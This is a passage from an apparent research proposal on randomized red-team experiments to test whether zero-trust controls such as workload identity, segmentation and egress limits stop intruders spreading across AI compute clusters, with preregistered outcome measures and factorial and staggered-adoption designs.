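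4. A tester receives control of the notebook server and has five working days to get as far as possible. Each tester attacks equal numbers of both kinds of cluster.
5. Other researchers score the results from logs without knowing which clusters had the controls.

This would take 240 working days of testing, or about a year of one person's work. AI agents could make many more attempts for less money, and human testers could repeat some of them to see whether the results agree. As with Anthropic's security tests, the researchers would first have to verify that the clusters were isolated.

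They should publish their outcome measures before they start, so that they can't pick the most flattering ones afterwards:

| Outcome | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Spread | Share of the other machines on which the tester could run a program |
| Theft | Whether the tester copied the weights, prompts or customer files |
| Speed | Hours until the tester took over a second machine |
| Detection | Hours until the monitoring raised an alert that a person would act on |
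| Abuse of permitted access | Number of files the tester took using only valid accounts |
| Cost | Added response time, legitimate requests refused, outages and hours of upkeep |

How far an intruder spreads is the most direct test of whether zero trust works as intended. Abuse of permitted access is worth measuring separately, because the controls may do little about it and averaging all the outcomes would hide that.

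Identical new clusters would still be tidier than real ones, so a follow-up could recruit companies that already plan to adopt zero trust and randomize the order in which they adopt it. Testers would attack every company's network at the start and every three months after that, and the companies still waiting would be the comparison group. No company would have to give up a security control permanently, and the repeated tests would show whether protection weakens as staff add exceptions.

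The researchers could also test which controls matter most. Three controls, such as workload identity, segmentation and egress limits, can be combined in eight ways. If the researchers assigned six of the 48 clusters to each combination, each control would be on in 24 clusters and off in the other 24. One control will probably have a smaller effect than the full set, so they might need more clusters to detect it. They would need still more to learn whether segmentation helps only once workload identity is in place. That would help an administrator who can fund only one project at a time decide which to do first.
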